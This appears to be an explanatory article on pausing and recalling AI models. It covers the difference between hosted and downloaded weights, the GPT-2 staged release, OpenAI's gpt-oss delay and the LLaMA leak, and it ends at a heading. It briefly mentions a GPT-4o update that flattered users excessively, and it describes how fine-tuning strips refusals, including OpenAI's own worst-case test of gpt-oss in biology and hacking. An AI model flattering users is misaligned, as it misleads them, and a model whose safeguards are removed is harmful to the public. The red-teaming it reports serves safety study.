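# Pausing the Release of AI Models: What a Restriction on Access Can Do, Why Copied Weights Cannot Be Recalled, and How Such Decisions Can Be Challenged

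## Model weights, hosted access, and the difference between a pause and a recall

Pausing an AI model means temporarily halting its release or people's access to it. Developers have paused releases while they tested a model for dangerous abilities or finished its safeguards, and governments have begun to order restrictions on particular models, as the United States did in June 2026 with two models from Anthropic. How much these measures can achieve depends on who has copies of the model. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can cut off access at any time. If other people have downloaded the model, the company can take down the file and ask them to delete their copies, but anyone who ignores the request can keep using the model.

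### What weights are and what it takes to run them

An AI model like those behind today's chatbots consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program. During training, the developer's computers adjust the weights repeatedly until the model produces the kind of output the developer wants, so the finished weights hold what the model has learned. The program sets out the model's architecture, the order in which a computer multiplies and adds the weights to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Anyone who has the weights, the matching code and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge.

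An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download and run. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) distinguishes such models from fully open-source ones, because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and code. Without these, outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still fine-tune it, which means training it further. Fine-tuning can adapt a model to a new language or task, and it can also remove safeguards, such as the model's trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

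Memory is the main practical hurdle, since the processors that run a model must have enough of it to hold the weights. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated the requirements for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model takes up 810 GB and needs at least 11 Nvidia H100 processors, which cost about $300,000, not including servers. Rounding each weight to one byte halves the memory and reduces the number of processors to eight. Developers can round further. OpenAI stored most of the weights of its two open-weight gpt-oss models at 4.25 bits each, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). This lets the larger model, with 117 billion weights, fit on a single 80 GB processor, and the smaller one run on a machine with 16 GB of memory, which many laptops have.

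Cost therefore limits who can run the biggest open-weight models, though people can rent processors by the hour. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This gives little protection, because one such group can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which people with far fewer skills can then download.

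### Hosted and downloaded models

A hosted model stays on servers that its provider controls, and people use it over a network. Shevlane (2022) observes in *Structured Access* that a file of weights is both information and a tool. Hosting lets people use the tool without giving them the information, which they could inspect, copy and pass on. The provider can watch how people use the model, block those who break the rules, change the rules later, and remove an ability that turns out to be harmful. A developer who hands over the file gives up these controls, because the developer cannot take the information back and recipients can share it again.

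Some developers have tried to compromise by publishing most of a system and withholding part of it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that Microsoft researchers published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot, while the rest could produce no text at all, so the restriction did not separate good uses from bad ones.

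Several options lie between complete secrecy and complete openness. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of access. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, each use seven, divided somewhat differently. The table combines all three classifications. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

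| Release option | What users get | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing | Anything, including never releasing the model |
| Hosted, through an app or website | Answers to their requests | Monitor, filter and limit use; block users; patch the model; switch it off |
| Hosted, through an API | The same answers, inside their own software | The same |
| Hosted, with fine-tuning | A customised version on the provider's servers | The same, and vet each customisation |
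| Gated download | A copy of the weights, after applying | Vet applicants and refuse further downloads |
| Open download | A copy of the weights, with no vetting | Take the file down; offer a newer version |
| Fully open | Weights, training data and code | The same, though others can now also retrain the model from the beginning |

A provider loses much of its control over a model once the weights leave its servers. Gated downloads are a form of managed access, in which someone decides who may use a model, for what and on what conditions. Solaiman considers them unreliable as a technical barrier because approved users can share their credentials or send the weights to somebody else. Brammer notes that the developer may learn who is downloading the model and may be able to revoke their privileges, but a leak gets around both safeguards, as happened with Meta's LLaMA model in 2023. Licence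 terms are also unreliable. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade. Ending a licence changes what the holder may lawfully do but does not stop the model from running.

While a developer hosts a model, it can widen or narrow access, as the hosted rows of the table show, opening an API one month and closing it the next. Once others have downloaded the weights, it can no longer withdraw the model. This is the argument for staged release, in which the developer widens access in steps and decides before each one whether to continue. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and the company then widened access and opened an API. It published the weights, the step it could not reverse, after it had completed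 its safety evaluations.

### How fast copies spread and how slowly they disappear

A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. A line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits, or 125 million bytes) per second copies the file in 1,120 seconds, about 19 minutes. The smaller gpt-oss model, at 12.8 GiB, would take under two minutes. Copying leaves the original intact, so the sender can start another copy at once.

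Now suppose that 1,000 people hold the 140 GB file when its developer asks for it to disappear, and that each deletes it with probability 0.99, independently of the others. This is far better compliance than anyone could expect. The chance that no copy survives is

0.99^1000 ≈ 0.00004,

or about 4 in 100,000. On average, ten copies remain. For even odds of complete deletion, each holder would have to comply with a probability of about 0.9993. And if a single copy survives, its holder can supply the other 999 people again in 13 days over the same line, sooner if the recipients pass it on.

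The formula assumes that holders decide independently, which is a simplification. They read the same news and receive the same legal notices, so they tend to make similar choices. If one cloud company held all 1,000 copies, it could delete them all, and the formula would greatly underestimate the chance of full deletion. If even one holder were determined to keep the file, that chance would be zero, and the formula would overestimate it. The figure of 1,000 is also invented, and nobody could find the true number for a real model because no register of holders exists. A website can count downloads from its own pages but not the copies that people then make for one another, so nobody could confirm that every copy was gone, even if it were true.

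### Pause, restriction, withdrawal and recall

People often use these words loosely, and the EU's AI Act has legal definitions for some of them. The plain definitions below distinguish what a measure can do about future supply from what it can do about copies already released.

| Measure | Meaning | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | A temporary halt to releasing a model, or to giving access to it | Stops use through the provider | Stops new downloads from the source that pauses; existing copies keep working |
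| Prospective restriction | A measure that governs conduct from its date onward and does not undo transfers already made | The provider can enforce it at the server | The authorities must enforce it holder by holder |
| Withdrawal | Ending further supply of a model from a given source | Ends use through that provider | Closes one source; other people's copies can replace it |
| Recall | Getting back or disabling copies that others already hold | Nothing to recall unless the weights have escaped | Succeeds only if every holder complies, or if the file contains a working lock |

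Withdrawing a model can still limit misuse after people have downloaded it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, removing a model from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face creates a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, though motivated people can find a copy elsewhere. Withdrawal may have more effect on very large models, because so many of their users depend on a company to run the model for them. The developer of an open-weight model also cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded. It can only publish a corrected version and hope that people switch to it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can correct a fault for every user at once.

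Tse and colleagues base their recommendations on this limit. If a model crosses one of their "red lines" before publication, they advise the developer to suspend the release. If the danger is discovered afterwards, they look to platforms that check who is downloading, companies that run the model for others, and researchers who trace altered versions back to their source. These measures are harder to enforce across borders because a government can most easily enforce an order against people within its own territory. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats misuse of open-weight models as a shared international concern because the risks spread across countries, and do so irreversibly once the weights are released.

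A true recall would need a lock in the file. Shevlane describes software keys that expire, and encrypted weights that perform well only when the user supplies a secret key. A developer could then disable a copy by declining to renew its key. Tse and colleagues call encryption and key management on the processor promising, but nobody has yet demonstrated them on a frontier model. The developer would also have to install the lock before publishing the weights, so it could not disable copies that people have already downloaded without one.

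### How the provider of a hosted model can lose control

Some of a model's abilities can be copied even if its weights stay on a server. One way to do this is distillation, which means training a second model on the first one's outputs. Somebody sends the hosted model many requests, saves the answers, and trains another model to give similar ones. Developers also distil their own models openly to make them cheaper to run. Solaiman and colleagues report that small distilled versions of DeepSeek's R1 work on a personal computer. To hinder distillation by outsiders, Shevlane suggests a cap on the number of requests each user may send. A cap slows the collection of answers and a pause ends it, but neither removes the answers somebody has already saved or the model they have trained on them.

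Theft of the weights is the more complete loss, because the thief obtains the model itself and can remove its safeguards. Companies differ widely in how well they protect their weights, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Securing hardware supply chains and buildings would probably take years. The report records no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but this is weak reassurance because a victim may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it. Leaks have happened, however. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022, intending to publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release.

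Even if no one distills or steals a paused model, the pause keeps its abilities out of reach only until someone else develops them. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap persists, pausing one hosted model gives defenders months of extra time.

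### What makes a decision open to challenge

Whoever controls access to a model decides for everyone who wants to use it. Shevlane concedes that hosting concentrates this power in developers, who may have a commercial interest in the outcome and answer to nobody for it. In Shevlane's view, publishing the weights does not give the public this power, because each user can then use the model as they like but has no say over what others do with it. Shevlane would have governments or independent bodies set the standards for access. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, ask companies to publish their criteria for extending, reversing and refusing access, and ask governments to consider how to help people who lose it.

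Contestability requires more than transparency. The people affected by a decision must be able to challenge it, with reasons and evidence, to someone who can change it. They first need to be told that the decision exists and which models, users and dates it covers. They also need reasons specific enough to rebut, such as a stated ability shown in a stated test, rather than just "security concerns". A deadline matters too, because a pause with no end date and no duty to renew it works as a ban.

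Evidence about a hosted model is harder to get than evidence about an open-weight one. Anyone with the hardware can repeat a test on published weights, but outsiders can test a hosted model only while the provider gives them access, so a pause may shut out the people who could check the grounds for it. The provider also holds the usage records that might show actual harm, and a government may rely on intelligence that it will not disclose. People challenging the pause then depend on a reviewer who can see material that they cannot.

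Whoever reviews a decision to restrict a model has to be independent of whoever made it. For a government order, the reviewer is usually a court conducting judicial review, which examines whether the authority acted lawfully, a narrower question than whether the model is dangerous. A company's decision to withhold a model often has no outside reviewer, and customers can do little more than complain or go to a competitor.

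Finally, the remedy has to arrive in time. If a court rules in the fifth month that a three-month pause was unlawful, it cannot restore the access that users lost. A court that lets a developer publish weights while the case continues has in effect decided the case, because a later ruling against publication cannot bring the copies back.

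## Delaying the publication of weights: GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss in 2025

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still decide not to. OpenAI used this freedom in 2019, when it released its text generator GPT-2 in steps over nine months, and again in July 2025, when it postponed its open-weight models, gpt-oss. The company chose how long to wait in both cases and eventually published the weights.

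### GPT-2, February to November 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, a small number by current standards, and could continue a sentence or two into several coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) listed the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and spam and phishing. OpenAI therefore published only the smallest version, with a technical paper and the code for producing text, and withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code.

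OpenAI called this an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped that fewer organisations would do so at first, and that the field would use the time to discuss how to publish such work. It promised to return to the question in six months. In May it adopted staged release, publishing a larger version and sharing the two largest with selected partners. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the episode, give this timeline:

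| 2019 | Largest version released | Released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Technical paper; code for producing text |
| May | 355 million weights | Sample texts from all four versions; a simple detector for such text |
| August | 774 million weights | First edition of the report; a template contract for sharing unreleased models |
| November | 1.5 billion weights | A stronger detector; an updated report |

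Four partners studied the model in the meantime. Cornell University looked at whether readers believed the text it generated, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism examined whether extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's output after the model had been fine-tuned.

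Under the template contract, a partner could use the model only for approved research, could not pass it on, and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. It also had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it, and needed written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. These terms protected the weights, but they gave the company a say over evidence about its own decision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, proposes that a neutral third party should choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering result.

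The Cornell work had the most direct influence on the release. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article, had it write the rest, and asked people how credible the result was. In an early test, where a person picked the most readable samples, the two largest versions scored about as well as the real articles. A later test selected the samples automatically. OpenAI reported average scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the version with 355 million weights, 6.72 for the one with 774 million and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the gain of only 0.19 points from the last doubling in size as a reason to publish. That argument depends on the 774-million version already being public, which it had been since August. The largest model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version, which was the one public in May.

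The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing and obtaining propaganda consistent with each ideology. It was harder to establish whether anyone was actually misusing the model. Solaiman and colleagues watched websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found talk of misusing GPT-2 but no working code. The talk had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to have little technical skill. The OpenAI team acknowledged that this monitoring would probably miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group, and they knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

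OpenAI also used the delay to work on detecting machine-written text. Its final detector recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a platform would need 99.9% to 99.99%. Platforms need such high accuracy when people write most of the posts. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of each kind, it flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six accusations are false. OpenAI concluded that platforms would have to combine detectors with human judgement and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address.

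### The replication

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though nobody had yet published a version with 1.5 billion weights. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, trained one and announced that he would release it, then changed his mind after talking to other researchers. He reported in *Addendum: Evaluation of My Model* that his model had nearly the same technical design as GPT-2 but performed significantly worse.

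In late August, shortly after OpenAI released the third version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published the weights of their own model with 1.5 billion parameters. It scored about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard tests they ran. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, puts the cost at about $50,000 of rented computing, which Google provided. The students had no previous experience with language models. They adapted another research team's published code for a similar model, Grover, and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had linked to, as OpenAI had done. They argued that if two beginners could do this, many others could too, and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text.

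OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). By then other groups had released larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan anyway to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

In their final report, Solaiman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI had become confident enough to publish because of useful applications, little sign of planned misuse, and the research on detection and bias. They believed that staged release had mainly affected people with low or middling skills, because well-resourced groups could build such a model themselves. They also found coordination difficult. OpenAI's decision depended on how far other groups had got with their replications, but it had mostly failed to find this out. They recommended better frameworks for weighing harms and benefits before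 publication, shared arrangements for risk analysis, and regular communication between laboratories.

The evidence is not enough to tell whether the delay prevented harm. OpenAI saw little misuse of GPT-2, which could be because the delay gave society time to prepare or because the model was never very useful to people who might misuse it.

### The case against withholding GPT-2, and the reply

Many researchers thought the delay was unjustified from the start. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, wrote in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that academics mostly said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity. Packt Hub, a technology news site, collected similar posts, including one by the machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar, who accused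 OpenAI of spreading fear and obstructing reproducibility. The EFF, a digital rights organisation, pointed out that a few journalists had been able to use the full model before the research came out.

Hugh Zhang, then at Stanford, made a fuller case for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019). He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Governments have to restrict access to bombs because knowing about them protects no one, but knowing that photographs can be edited does protect people against fakes, and Zhang thought this was why Photoshop had done so little damage. He expected the public to become sceptical of machine-written text in the same way. He also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to be dangerous. In OpenAI's best-known sample, a story about unicorns, the animals have one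 horn in the first sentence and four in the next. Withholding the model prevented other researchers from checking OpenAI's results or building on them.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He worried more about faked public opinion than about false articles. Somebody had sent the US communications regulator large numbers of invented comments against its net neutrality rules, which were recognizable as fake because their wording was nearly identical. GPT-2 could word each one differently. This answers Zhang's point about the unicorns, because a two-sentence comment leaves little room for contradictions. It also weakens the comparison with Photoshop, because a reader who knows that fake commenters exist still cannot tell which commenters are fake, and may come to distrust the real ones.

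The two pieces were closer on timing than their titles suggest. Zelikman expected a copy of the full model to appear online within a few months whatever OpenAI did, and thought governments and large companies could already build their own. He valued the delay mainly because it gave lawmakers a chance to act. Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for a deceptive technology and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date. OpenAI had promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. Critics could have held the company to a fixed date, but if the partners had found something alarming, OpenAI would have had to publish on schedule anyway or explain why it hadn't.

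### The July 2025 delay and the tests on gpt-oss

Six years later, OpenAI was preparing its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. It had already postponed the launch once that summer when its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a second delay on 12 July 2025, a few days before the planned date. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reproduced his post, in which he said that the company needed time to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas, and did not know how long this would take. He was cautious because, he said, weights cannot be pulled back once they are out. OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models in August.

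Developers of earlier open-weight models had usually reported how often the finished model refused dangerous requests. This shows little about what happens after release, since anyone can train the refusals away. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead fine-tuned the larger gpt-oss model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, then tested it. They assumed an attacker who had expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. The fine-tuned model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI did not publish it.

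The team wanted to know whether the altered model would reach the "High" level in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The team also compared the altered model with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

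| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Altered gpt-oss compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Four biology tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, often by small margins |
| Four biology tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
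| Attacks on simulated networks | Neither succeeded without hints | Not compared |

On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the unaltered gpt-oss. The exception was a new test based on 52 laboratory procedures that biologists had written from their own experience and that were not available online. The team asked the models what had gone wrong when a step failed, and gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open-weight models even before any alteration. Wallace and colleagues therefore acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public. In hacking, the extra training made hardly any difference. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them.

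In the study, OpenAI did not fine-tune the Chinese models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them and made gpt-oss look more exceptional than it was. But it had limited training data and fairly simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might get more out of gpt-oss. Another limitation is that many of the tests measured harmless skills as proxies for dangerous ones.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and, according to OpenAI's model card, concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. The company went ahead with the release. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to this decision. They also warn that if every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those already published, a series of small steps can make open-weight models dangerous without any single release looking reckless. They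 want developers to judge the absolute risk as well. The same problem had come up with GPT-2, when OpenAI compared its largest version with the one it had published three months earlier.

Besides safety, a company may consider competition when it times a release. In October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a model about as capable as GPT-3 soon, before the rival company Stability AI or somebody else did. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new ventures to raise money. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, quotes the email, which became public through the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman. The email does not explain the 2025 delay, but it shows why outsiders might want to see the evidence behind a developer's choice of date.

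### How long a delay keeps a model out of reach

A delay stops affecting what people can download on the earlier of two dates: when the developer publishes the model, or when somebody else publishes an equivalent one. If the developer would otherwise have published on date S, actually publishes on date R, and an equivalent appears on date E, then

effective delay = min(R, E) − S,

or zero if the equivalent was already available on date S.

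For the largest GPT-2 model, S is 14 February 2019 and R is 5 November, 264 days later. E is late August, when the Brown students published their replication. The delay kept a model of this quality from the public for a little over six months. OpenAI withheld its own for about ten more weeks, while anyone could download the students' model. Leahy's version performed much worse, so it would not have counted as an equivalent even if he had released it.

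The formula applies to people who depend on downloads. Groups that could train their own model did not have to wait for either date, and several had trained one by August. OpenAI may also have brought the second date forward by announcing the model, which showed everyone that the approach worked. Withholding the weights then gave the Brown students a reason to show that others could reproduce them.

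With gpt-oss, the effective delay was close to zero for most of the biological abilities that OpenAI tested, because other open-weight models already had them. The postponement still let OpenAI finish its tests while it could cancel the release, as it could have done if the altered model had reached High. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast gpt-oss with an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, a hosted model, flatter users excessively. OpenAI reverted to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, whose larger version people were downloading from the website Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

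For a model at the frontier, the second date depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Estimates vary with the date and the task:

- In 2024 the research group Epoch AI put the lag at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, as Özcan and colleagues report.
- Casper and colleagues gave 6 to 12 months in March 2026, but relied on studies from 2024 and 2025.
- The UK AI Security Institute's estimate of August 2026, mentioned above, is four to seven months. It covers only cyber capabilities.

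The most recent figure suggests that a developer who withholds a frontier model with strong hacking abilities can expect an open-weight equivalent within about half a year of the closed model first reaching that level. If the developer pauses the model three months after that point, the pause will have an effect for perhaps another one to four months. The lag is an average, so it cannot predict the date for any particular model. One developer's restraint also does not bind others, as the 2026 dispute over Kimi K3 and other Chinese open-weight models showed. The same estimate applies when companies delay hosted models, as several did in 2026, but they can still withdraw access after release.

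### What developers can do only before release

A developer cannot repair copies that other people hold, so it has to build any lasting safeguard into the weights before publishing them. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, compares the available methods and rates two as especially important: removing dangerous material from the training data, and letting auditors examine the full model before release. The paper describes these ratings as best guesses. Content filters that run alongside a model are less useful against a determined attacker, who can switch them off. The institute also found that people can undo current safeguards added by fine-tuning a finished model in minutes, with a few dozen training examples.

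Filtering the training data works differently, because the model never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove text about biological topics with dangerous uses. A keyword search let through more than 90% of the documents. In one version, a small language model then checked the rest, which took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every document the keyword search had flagged, 8.42% of the main training set.

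The filtered models had much less knowledge of the targeted topics and did as well as the unfiltered one on everything else the researchers measured. When the researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge, the filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant text. That was more than ten times as long as earlier safeguards, which had generally failed within a few hundred steps.

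This is the best evidence so far that a safeguard can survive publication, but it has limits. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05% of the 550 billion on which the researchers had trained each model, and an attacker with millions of dollars could afford far more. The models were also small, and a larger one might infer dangerous knowledge from harmless sources. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it receives, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that another type of safeguard helped against this, but none of the defences they tried withstood an attack that combined outside information with further training.

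OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company had filtered hazardous biological material out of the training data and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict, so the reduction had made no clear difference.

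The two findings are compatible. Halving a model's exposure to a subject is much milder than trying to remove the subject, and a capable model may learn as much from the half that remains. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filtering matter a great deal, but note that developers seldom publish enough to compare them. From the studies so far, they conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science and engineering, and does little for narrow topics or for tendencies such as producing toxic language or complying with harmful requests. Nobody yet knows whether it can work for hacking. Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so removing it would also make a model worse at finding and fixing security flaws.

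Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any known safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make safeguards harder to remove. They report that people have already published thousands of open-weight language models altered specifically to disable safeguards.

A developer therefore needs to know before release what its model can do without its safeguards. Auditors with full access can modify the model as an attacker would, whereas ordinary testers can only send it requests. With gpt-oss, OpenAI did the fine-tuning itself and brought in SecureBio to help test the result. Outside researchers have been able to repeat and extend this work since August 2025, when they got the weights, but if they find that OpenAI underestimated the risk, the company can no longer cancel the release.

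## Trying to take weights back: the LLaMA leak and later withdrawals

OpenAI could delay GPT-2 and gpt-oss because it still controlled the weights. Meta lost that control over its language model LLaMA in March 2023, a week after offering the weights to researchers. Several companies have since tried to withdraw models they had published themselves, in one case within hours. People could still get every one of these models, though sometimes with more effort or at greater legal risk.

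### How Meta lost control of LLaMA

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company wanted researchers without large computing budgets to study such models. To prevent misuse, it would license LLaMA only for noncommercial research and grant access case by case to people from universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Successful applicants received a download link.

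On Friday 3 March, a user of the forum 4chan posted a torrent of the model. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that the link spread quickly. Someone proposed adding the link to LLaMA's official page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* interpreted this as mockery of the application process.

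Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher, described what happened next in an interview he published under the username shawwn. The torrent was going to take more than 16 hours, so he looked through the files that had already arrived. One of them contained the download link that Meta had sent to the leaker, and it still worked. He downloaded LLaMA directly from Meta at 220 megabytes per second and told other people how to do the same. Meta shut off the link within two hours of his announcement. He set up a replacement in about 90 minutes by copying everything to Cloudflare, an internet company whose storage service doesn't charge for downloads, and pointing his download script there. He assumed that thousands of people used it.

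Meta could disable the link because it led to the company's own servers, but it had no such control over the torrent or Presser's copy. It had lost control of the files when the leaker finished downloading them, before either copy existed. Until then, it could have refused the application or cancelled the link.

Vetting affects who gets the first copies, and it has to succeed with every recipient. Suppose Meta had approved 1,000 people and each had a 99.9% chance of keeping the files private. If they acted independently, the chance of no leak would be 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Meta kept its application process after the leak and told reporters that the process balanced responsibility and openness. But by then it could only screen people who chose to apply. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that this was the worst possible position, because the model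 was still fairly closed to the general public while any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

Requiring approval for access also did not guarantee that the model would be used well. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article about the leak, describes a Discord chatbot that the software engineer Alfredo Ortega built from the 13-billion-parameter version. Its users prompted it to produce hate speech. Ortega, a 4chan user, said he had downloaded the model legitimately.

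### Takedown notices and the senators' letter

Meta turned to copyright law. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a copyright owner can ask a website to remove infringing material. A site that complies promptly avoids liability for what its users uploaded, so sites usually comply without waiting for a court order. An uploader who objects can send a counter-notice, giving a name and address and accepting the jurisdiction of a federal court. The site restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the owner sues.

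Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta had begun sending such requests soon after the leak. The chief executive of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, publicly warned users against uploading the weights. On 20 March an agent for Meta sent GitHub a notice naming one repository, Presser's llama-dl (Meta, 2023). The agent had reviewed a sample of the repository's forks (copies made by other users) and believed that all or most of the forks infringed too. GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

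One letter thus closed hundreds of GitHub pages, but those pages held llama-dl, a tool for downloading the model, and GitHub had no control over the torrent. Such a takedown also needs little evidence. Meta's agent did not claim to have checked every fork, and no judge reviewed the claim before the takedown. The users could object, but only by identifying themselves to a company that might sue them.

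Anyone contesting Meta's takedown notice could have argued that copyright didn't cover the weights, because it protects human expression and a computer calculates weights from text that mostly belongs to other people. Meta could have replied that its staff made creative choices about the data and the training. The notice described Meta as the owner of copyright "and/or" other exclusive rights, without explaining which rights covered the weights.

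In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the company should have expected the leak, given its minimal protections. They acknowledged that open models help research and competition, but pointed out that LLaMA would write a message impersonating somebody's son to ask for money, which ChatGPT refused to do. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria, what it had done to trace copies, and whether it had considered offering the model through an API instead.

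Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but told Meta's staff that the company remained committed to open science. A week later, VentureBeat reported that Meta was working on a version for commercial use, and Llama 2 followed in July. By 2024, Meta was publishing weights on a much larger scale. In comments to the US Copyright Office, Meta (2024) said people had downloaded its Llama 3 models more than 1.2 million times within a week.

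Some researchers thought the senators exaggerated the danger. Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best hosted models and that releasing it was not an unacceptable risk. He added that an institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since published a better model, so LLaMA's release had made little difference to the spread of the technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to the letter itself because he feared that lawmakers would use such letters to pressure the platforms that host open models, and so regulate them without passing a law. If a company gives in to a letter, its users have no order to challenge in court.

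### The models built from LLaMA

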